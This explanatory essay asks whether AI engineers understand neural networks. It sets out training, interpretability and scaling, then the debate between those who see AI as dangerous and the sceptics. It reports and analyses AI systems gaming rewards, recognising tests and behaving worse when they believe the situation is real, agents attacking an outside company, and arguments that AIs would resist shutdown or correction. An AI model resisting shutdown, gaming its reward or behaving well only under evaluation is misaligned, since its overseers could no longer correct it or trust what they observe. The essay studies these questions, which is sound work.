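# Do the engineers who build AI systems understand them? The dispute between those who see AI as dangerous and those who call the danger science fiction

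## How a network is trained, and what it could mean to understand it

The AI systems that most people now use, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by trial and correction on enormous amounts of data. Many of the people who build such systems say they do not know how the trained networks work inside. Experts draw different conclusions from this. The danger view is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, partly because its builders neither understand nor reliably shape what they train. The sceptical view is that such a catastrophe is science fiction, or too remote to matter. The normal-technology view is that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology whose harms come mainly from how people and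 firms use it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "understand", which covers several kinds of knowledge, and engineers have more of some than of others.

### Written rules and trained numbers

A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because a programmer wrote a line of code that sets the rate. If the deduction is wrong, someone finds the line and corrects it. Much early AI worked this way. Demichelis (2026) writes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that until the 2010s most AI programs operated on symbols that meant something to a reader, such as "red" or "dog", so explaining them was hardly a problem. With a neural network, however, programmers write a procedure for learning from examples, and the network then works from what it has learned "instead of relying on hand-written instructions" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

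The smallest possible case shows how that goes. Take a "network" with a single weight w, which multiplies any input by w, and give it one training example: the input 2 should produce 6. The measure of error, which engineers call the loss, is the squared difference between output and target, (2w − 6)². Training starts from an arbitrary value, here w = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 36. The procedure then works out in which direction the loss falls. The slope of the loss with respect to w, called the gradient, is 8w − 24, which at w = 0 comes to −24. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. So the procedure moves w against the gradient, by an amount that a chosen step size controls. With a step size of 0.05:

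w = 0 − 0.05 × (−24) = 1.2

At 1.2 the gradient is −14.4, and w rises to 1.92. The next step raises it to 2.352. Each step closes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps w is about 2.98. Nobody typed a 3 into this program, but anyone can see from w that it learned to multiply by three.

Full-sized networks use the same rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights together, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Developers often use refined versions of this rule, but the idea is the same.

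With two weights, w and b, and an output of wx + b, the single example no longer determines what the weights will be. If both weights start at zero, training ends at w = 2.4 and b = 1.2, which gives 6 for the input 2 and 25.2 for the input 10. If b starts at 4 instead, training ends at w = 0.8 and b = 4.4, and the output for 10 is 12.4. Both networks fit the training data perfectly but follow different rules. The difference comes entirely from the starting values, which in practice are random.

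### From one weight to 379 billion

A language model is trained this way on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a step called attention updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability was 1 and about 0.69 if it was one half.

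Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers (mostly weights) that stay fixed afterwards. To turn an input into an output, the network computes other numbers, called activations, which change with every prompt.

Companies seldom publish the details of their largest training runs. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models and releases their data, code and training logs. The largest has 379 billion parameters in 61 layers. The main stage of its training used 15.1 trillion tokens and adjusted its weights 450,000 times, or once for about every 34 million tokens.

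The run needed constant attention. Normally the loss falls smoothly, but now and then it leaps. Near step 199,555 it went from about 0.9 to about 18, which corresponds to giving the true next token a probability of one in 65 million. The run restarted from the weights saved at step 199,500, but the loss leapt again. Of six attempts that got as far as step 199,538, five failed there or within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 finally got the run past that point. Soon afterwards the loss leapt again, and the run restarted from one saved copy more than forty times before going back to an earlier one helped. Over the whole main stage, the team went back to an earlier copy in this way 40 times. The team hypothesizes that the leaps went on so late into training because it had held the step size constant for too long. Going back to an earlier copy worked without anyone first having to find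 out which weights had gone wrong.

Training a model to predict the next token is not enough to make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model from Meta that had received no other training. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gave the right name, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train such a model further, first by showing it examples of instructions with good responses. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic check can replace the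 reward model. The K2 Team used such scoring to train its largest model separately in five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning, and then took a few minutes to merge the five resulting sets of weights into one.

All this feedback is based on what the model writes or does, and it doesn't specify the internal process that produces those results. Repairs are also indirect. When the team's small models fell into endless repetition, the team had no faulty line of code to correct, so it gave them a short extra round of training on examples of their own repetitive output.

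Some researchers therefore compare training a model to gardening. In April 2025, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg described planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it, and then asked, "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that developers are far less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software: "you're sort of growing it." The comparison fits the finished model better than the training process. Developers, unlike gardeners, can return a model to an earlier stage and train it again from there, as the K2 Team did. They also have an exact reading of every number in the model, which botanists don't have for every cell in a plant.

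Engineers can do the equivalent of that reading, but they learn less from it than one might expect. At one parameter a second, a person would need about 12,000 years to read through the K2 Team's largest model. Interpreting the weights is a bigger obstacle than their number. The weight in the one-weight network happened to match an idea that people already had, but a weight in a large network has no separate function, because its effect depends on billions of others and on the input. Activations are hardly easier to interpret. Demichelis says that nobody can know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of thing.

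There may also be no short description of a trained network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts two games. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has reduced expert play at Go to a list of rules, and networks that play it well reflect the game's complexity. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song is about red ones, and none of this follows from anything simpler. A network that knows as much has to store it all. This is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a language that describes trained networks compactly. The conjecture also applies only to complete descriptions, and a partial one could still be useful.

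### Four kinds of understanding

One engineer may say that her company knows exactly how its model works while a colleague says that nobody does, and both may be right because they mean different things. She may mean that the company knows the architecture and the training procedure, or that it can predict how performance will change with more data and a bigger network. He may mean that nobody knows the mechanisms that produce the trained model's behavior, or that nobody can explain or predict a particular answer.

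Nobody disputes that engineers know the architecture and the training procedure, since they wrote both. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to write such code. (Outsiders know much less about commercial models, but that is because the details are trade secrets.) Knowing the procedure is different, however, from knowing why it produces a particular result. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even designers with full access may not know why. The result depends on the training data and on the random starting weights, as in the two-weight example, and each update changes the starting point for the next. Since these properties belong to the way networks learn, Stein and Raidl think that some of the ignorance may be impossible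 to eliminate.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing data, and they expect a theory of training that resembles physics. Still, the two positions are closer than they look, because Simon and colleagues concede that following individual parameters in practical systems is nearly hopeless, and they look for laws about aggregates instead. One such law involves the limit on step size, which also appears in the one-weight example, where any step size above 0.25 makes w overshoot 3 by more each time. The largest safe step depends on how sharply the loss curves. In typical networks that train on all their data at every step, the curvature rises until the chosen step size is at the limit of what is safe, and then hovers around that level. Researchers can now explain the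 hovering quite well, but they have proofs of the rise only for simplified networks.

Predicting performance is the point on which engineers' knowledge looks most like ordinary engineering. The usual formula, called a scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller training runs. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms shrink as the network and the data grow: if a were 0.3, each doubling of the network would cut the middle term by about 19 per cent. The regularity is real. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models, nearly ten times apart in size, followed almost the same curve once the team had adjusted for their final loss. It is also easy to miss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations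 of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations no law was visible, with 64 a rough one appeared, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one. And nobody knows why the loss follows this type of formula at all, or can reliably work out the exponents in advance.

People buy a model for what it can do rather than for its low loss, and forecasts of particular abilities are much weaker. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks followed a simple trend closely in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. It introduces a neural network that beat the standard formula by 44 per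 cent in forecasting performance across 66 tasks, though using a second network to make the forecast may add little understanding of the first. A company can thus know fairly well, before paying to train its next model, how good the model will be at predicting text, but have a much poorer idea of what it will be able to do.

When people say that nobody understands AI, they usually mean that nobody knows the mechanisms inside it. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a system's abilities and "in almost all cases, do not". One of their examples suggests why guessing at these mechanisms is unreliable. A small transformer had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves,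 rather than adding and carrying as people would, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the available explanations of large models as partial, and as confined to processes simpler than the abilities that make these models interesting. The remaining dispute is over how much researchers have learned by looking inside models, how far they can get, and whether anyone needs such knowledge to use a model safely.

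People disagree even about what would count as explaining a particular output. Anyone who has the weights can account for an answer exactly by running the network again and recording every multiplication, but that record is useless to a reader. A more helpful explanation identifies what mattered most in one case. Demichelis mentions image classifiers that came to equate snow with wolves, because every wolf in their training pictures stood in snow. It is useful to know that snow decided the result for one photograph, but that isn't enough to predict what the classifier will do with a wolf on sand. Sharkey and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which understanding a network's decisions means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Engineers are nowhere near predicting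 the behaviour of large models in that way.

People who ask why a model gave an answer may be looking for a single reason that does not exist. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the outputs of language models come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms, some reliable and some not, and several coalitions may each be enough for a task, with none of them necessary. An explanation that names one mechanism can therefore be correct and still mislead, since an unreliable mechanism may produce the next answer to a very similar question. The paper proposes asking whether sound mechanisms reliably take control of the output when they should. For a doctor or a judge deciding whether to trust a model, this is a better question than why the model gave a particular answer, but only someone who knows the mechanisms can answer it.

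## The case that AI is dangerous because it is not understood

Those who see AI as dangerous start from an admission by the heads of leading AI companies that they do not understand how their systems work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the fullest version in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake when it is usually accurate.

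Amodei traces several risks to this opacity. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict whether it will cause unintended harm, so they struggle to rule it out. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and watching it from outside is a poor way to detect deceit. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also worries about misuse, because a model may contain information that would help someone build a biological weapon, and developers discover only by trial which tricks get past their filters. Opacity also makes it hard to get evidence of how serious the danger is. Since nobody can catch a model "thinking" deceitful thoughts, people are left with theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable. Amodei sympathises with both reactions.

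Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concedes less. At a summit in Geneva in May 2024, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether OpenAI had worked out what happens inside its models. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet Thompson can follow rules and explain his thinking. He also said that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

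In September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as Axios reported. People often quote this alongside the Geneva remark, but it concerns AI's effects rather than how it works. Someone could know every mechanism in a model and still not know how it would affect the economy or computer security. Altman was also less gloomy than the line suggests. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he spoke of "sailing in unknown waters" but added that everything had gone quite well so far.

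In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later told the British Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm eventually acknowledged that it wasn't true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic of those who see AI as dangerous, describe this episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

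### From opacity to loss of control

A system can be opaque and harmless, so the danger view needs an argument as well as an admission. It runs roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a system for what it does, and developers do not choose or see the aims that it acquires.
2. Different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training and tests, then different behaviour afterwards.
3. As systems become more capable, people let them act for longer and with less supervision, so a difference in aims matters more.
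4. For many different aims, it is useful to acquire resources and to stay switched on.
5. A system whose aims nobody can inspect may therefore resist correction, and its developers may find out too late.

The two-weight network in the previous section shows the problem on a small scale, since training could leave it with different rules that fitted the same example. The same can happen with systems that act in an environment. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, gives examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Developers can also reward the wrong thing from the start. An agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low put a bucket over its head and stopped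 watering.

A language model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal state of a test model so that it treated its situation as real, it behaved worse. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

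### Why many aims favour staying switched on

The claim about resources and survival is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists improving oneself, preserving oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even an agent with no will to live would have a reason to preserve itself if it must survive to achieve its goal.

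This leads to the off-switch problem. If an agent will achieve more of its aim by running than by stopping, it has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. It has a similar reason to prevent anyone from changing its aim, since an agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it is made to want something else. The strength of the reason depends on the aim. Survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee, while an aim with no natural end makes survival useful indefinitely. Developers could punish any power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn rewards. Such training might therefore favour systems that seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

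A small calculation shows why the result does not seem to depend on any particular aim. Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If nothing is known about its aims, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so nine out of ten such agents would keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar theorems in 2021, and Tarsney (2025) develops a more general version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including gambles between outcomes, and gives the agent randomly drawn preferences. If one option offers everything that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose it.

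Often, however, neither option contains the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because the second would leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third. Nobody can say which option gives the agent more power, in a sense that would predict its choice, without knowing something about its aims.

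Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is true but may predict little in a world like today's, where even the strongest actors face rivals and pursuing power is risky. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome and would tempt most agents whatever their goals. The argument is therefore rather weak for a chatbot and strongest for the kind of system that most worries those who see AI as dangerous.

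Much of this reasoning would stand even if models were transparent. Training would still reward behaviour, developers would still want systems that can work for weeks, and resources would still be useful. But with transparent models, developers could see which of several possible aims training had produced, and whether a system was preparing to resist them. Opacity is therefore essential to the last step, where developers find out too late, and to the part of the second step about telling good aims from bad ones by tests alone.

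Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares point out, being able to read a bad aim in an AI's thoughts would not automatically let anyone remove it. Training the model until the bad reading goes away would make the readings less useful as a check. Amodei wants interpretability to test a model independently of its training, as a hidden exam tests a student, and training directly on the readings would destroy that independence.

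### From unknown aims to harmful ones

The weakest step in the case is from "we cannot inspect its aims" to "its aims are probably harmful". Ignorance alone gives no more reason to expect bad aims than good ones. Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill this gap by showing that even innocent aims lead to dangerous behaviour, but Thorstad argues that it shows much less. An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it, and an agent that pursues some power may stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whether an AI would resist being switched off. An action that serves one of an agent's goals may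 not serve its goals as a whole, and a global catastrophe would ruin many of them.

Thorstad also disputes the counting. He replaces the single "off" outcome with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the reasoning that made nine agents in ten avoid the switch, most agents would now enter this network. If one replies that an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep forever amounts to being off, then the number of outcomes no longer determines what most agents would do, and the original calculation fails. In any case, training does not draw aims at random. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes what people think about right and wrong.

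Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a scenario of Russell's in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours so that it can find a cure for cancer faster. The model answered that it would not do this, because its purpose would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would follow instructions so literally that it caused a disaster. It is much weaker evidence about the AI's aims. A system with harmful aims and a good knowledge of ethics would give the same answer, and Thorstad himself remarks that a system bent on disempowering humanity would hardly announce it.

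Some people who see AI as dangerous respond by dropping the claim that the danger is probable. Tarsney thinks a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim to have shown that the chance is that high. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that an argument that establishes the direction of an effect but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

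Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking systems. He thinks it mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. In his experience, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. *On the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, answers that single-minded pursuit is the conclusion of a careful argument, and that Amodei is wrong to call it a hidden assumption.

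He still makes a more modest argument. Models already develop many strange behaviours that nobody wanted. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, some of those will be destructive, and the damage could grow as models become more powerful. A model might absorb from science fiction the expectation that AIs rebel, or conclude from the harm people do to animals that humanity should be wiped out. People can't count on well-behaved systems to restrain the others, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models, so they could fail together.

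This version is easier to defend because it does not depend on a theory of what most aims favour. But it gives no way to estimate the fractions, so it is a better argument for precaution than for a forecast. Amodei's reading of the evidence has changed. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was citing an attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

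### Possible, likely or the default

How alarmed people are depends largely on how they judge that weak step. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster by default if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people. They admire interpretability research and have urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They compare today's understanding of AI with that of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers, they write, could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant, and work on modern AI has not reached a thousandth of that understanding, a figure they say they did not calculate. Because each new generation of models is more complex than the last, they doubt the research will catch up at its current pace.

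Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, consider catastrophe a serious possibility but do not expect it. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signer need not think extinction likely, since even a modest chance of it would justify the priority.

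Amodei thinks that researchers may learn to see inside models in time. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, as an MRI scan does in a patient. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. In September 2026 he concluded that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. He argued that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that with the right choices the risks could become "very small".

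Others who share his premises think this far too hopeful. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is. He initially read Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h. The November essay included a trial rule that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected his figure to 85 km/h.

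Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

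## The case that the danger is science fiction

Sceptics think that proposals to slow AI down address a problem that does not exist, or will not exist for a very long time. They give four main reasons. First, today's systems lack the abilities and motives that the danger stories require. Second, engineers know that the systems are statistical predictors of text. Third, forecasts of catastrophe extrapolate from past trends and take their plots from films. Fourth, talk of catastrophe helps to sell AI and distracts from the harm it already does. Sceptics who share one of these reasons may disagree about the others. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun is trying to build more intelligent machines, while the linguist Emily Bender denies, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the phrase refers to any coherent set of technologies.

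### Missing abilities and motives

LeCun built an early kind of neural network that phone cameras still use, and he later spent 12 years at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. "It's complete BS," LeCun said, as quoted in an April article from Brown University (2026). In Paris in July, he granted that these models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video or the signals from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He thinks this is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

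His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models instead. These models learn from video and other sensory data how the physical world behaves. Given a situation and a possible action, a world model predicts what will happen. A system can then plan by testing many actions in the model and choosing the one with the best predicted result, much as a person imagines how a full cup will tip before picking it up. The company also wants its systems to have lasting memory, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

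If LeCun is right, making language models larger will not turn them into the superhuman planners that worry those who see AI as dangerous. But the abilities he finds missing are mainly physical, and a system that can write code may be able to attack a computer network even if it can't load a dishwasher. The attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September did not require robots.

LeCun's alternative also resembles the systems that worry people who see AI as dangerous. In a talk he gave while still at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his goal was to build systems that learn how the world works, remember, and plan their actions to fulfil an objective. Such a system is close to the agent in the off-switch argument. People could at least read an objective that an engineer had written down, whereas they cannot read aims that a system picks up in training. But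 the system's model of the world would still come from training, and engineers would have no obvious advantage in understanding it.

A capable machine might also not want anything. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a version of this argument in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, reposted by Robohub (2015). He saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to software that would "turn evil", and said that most people he talked to did not think computers were on the way to sentience. One can add that people and animals got their drives from evolution, and a program that predicts words has no such history. But according to the off-switch argument, a machine could resist being shut down without malice or sentience, as long as it had an aim that staying on would serve. Ng's argument is therefore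 stronger for a model that answers a question and stops than for an agent that works on a task for days.

In the same interview, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, people on Mars may be dying of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison in March 2016 and worried about jobs instead.

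The comparison combines two claims: that the problem is remote, and that nobody can usefully start on it. Ng supported the first by arguing that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. That example is now dated. Bender, a critic of the technology, writes that translators have seen their work dry up and now get offers to correct machine output for less money. Ng's underlying point that people learn from far less text still holds. His second claim is weaker now because researchers have plenty to work on. Sharkey and colleagues published a long list of open problems in interpretability in 2025. Ng was talking about the systems of a decade ago, so his remarks are not a judgment of today's.

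Ng also expected people to stop understanding how machines reached their conclusions. He thought this would make the machines look more brilliant and did not treat it as a reason for alarm.

### What "predicting text" leaves open

Other sceptics deny that the systems are mysterious. Their slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means. The paper described a language model as stitching together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

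In her 2026 article, Bender adds an explanation of why people think otherwise. To make sense of a sentence, a reader has to imagine what its author was trying to convey, and readers do this by reflex even when there is no author. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules for turning statements into questions. Someone who typed "You hate me" might get the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary, who had begun chatting with the program, asked him to leave the room so he would not see the conversation. Bender grants that today's chatbots are far more complex but says they too only manipulate the forms of language. She suspects that testers who see reasoning are misreading a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. She therefore finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call the source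 of the models' abilities mysterious.

In *The Black Box Myth*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) writes, "We know how LLMs work". He says that they associate words in a vast mathematical space, and that the part that remains opaque is how training draws particular correlations from so much data.

The trouble with this argument is that "predicts text" describes a task but not how a model performs it. Suppose developers train a program to continue strings such as "417 + 285 =", using whole numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible sums. A program trained on 10,000 of them could store those answers and have no way to work out the other 990,000, or it could learn to add and get them all right. Both programs would be statistical predictors of text, so that description would not be enough to tell which one training had produced.

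In late 2024, many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which parts of a small Meta model became active when it was asked the question, and compared those parts with a catalogue of the text that usually activated each one. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* website, some of the most active parts responded to the 11 September attacks, to dates in general or to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

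A sceptic could fairly reply that the explanation was a statistical association between words, as Salvaggio says. But nobody could have deduced which association it was from the fact that the model predicts text. Software version numbers, where 9.11 also follows 9.9, would have been an equally good guess.

Other sciences have the same difficulty. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that even if people can reduce everything to simple laws, they can't necessarily start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". Every animal consists of atoms, but someone who knows all about atoms still has to study a snake to find out whether it is venomous. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the differential, the part of a car that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation based on quantum fields would be true, but someone who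 asks how a differential works wants to hear about its gears.

Sceptics argue, with some force, that knowing a model's components limits what can be inside it, even if it doesn't explain everything. Salvaggio agrees with Amodei that engineers cannot trace or edit the connections inside a model, but he rejects the inference from unexplained arithmetic to a hidden mind that weighs right and wrong. Bender puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a model can reason. She argues that they usually point to scores on a limited set of tests, which don't establish a general ability without a theory of how the system produces its answers.

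This answer works against anyone who treats engineers' ignorance of how a system works as evidence that it has a mind. It doesn't show that engineers know enough to rule out dangerous behaviour, because a system could cause harm through ordinary computation. "Predictor of text" has also become a less complete description since developers began training models further on feedback about their answers. Salvaggio says that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's output, but developers use this further training partly to change that. Mitchell has since distinguished language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and she doesn't count those systems as parrots.

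"Haphazard stitching" is a claim about the mechanism, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that a model reasons. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, concludes that the parrot argument fails on some readings and holds on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. The original paper never claimed that the models were fully understood. According to *Stochastic parrot*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the paper's list of dangers included inscrutability, since undetectable biases may cause unexpected harm.

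### Builders, critics and investors

Unexpectedly, some of the harshest critics of AI's abilities insist that people know how it works, while those who make and sell it say that they do not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team studies "mysterious black boxes that can do magical things", a description Salvaggio would call myth-making.

Nobody can explain in detail why language models do as well as they do, and the two sides may be responding to that same gap. Amodei accepts the performance and concludes that there is something important to explain, while Bender takes the lack of an explanation as a reason to doubt that the performance means what it seems to mean. Better results on problems that a model cannot have seen before make her view harder to defend, and models have kept passing limits that sceptics set for them. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review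 of *The AI Con*, the 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, says that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 and that the two admit to not using the technology.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is an exception to this pattern, because it was enthusiastic about AI's abilities and also denied that the systems were opaque. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen attacked "doomers" in a 7,000-word manifesto in June 2023, as Gordon reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). Later that year, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the firm claimed that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

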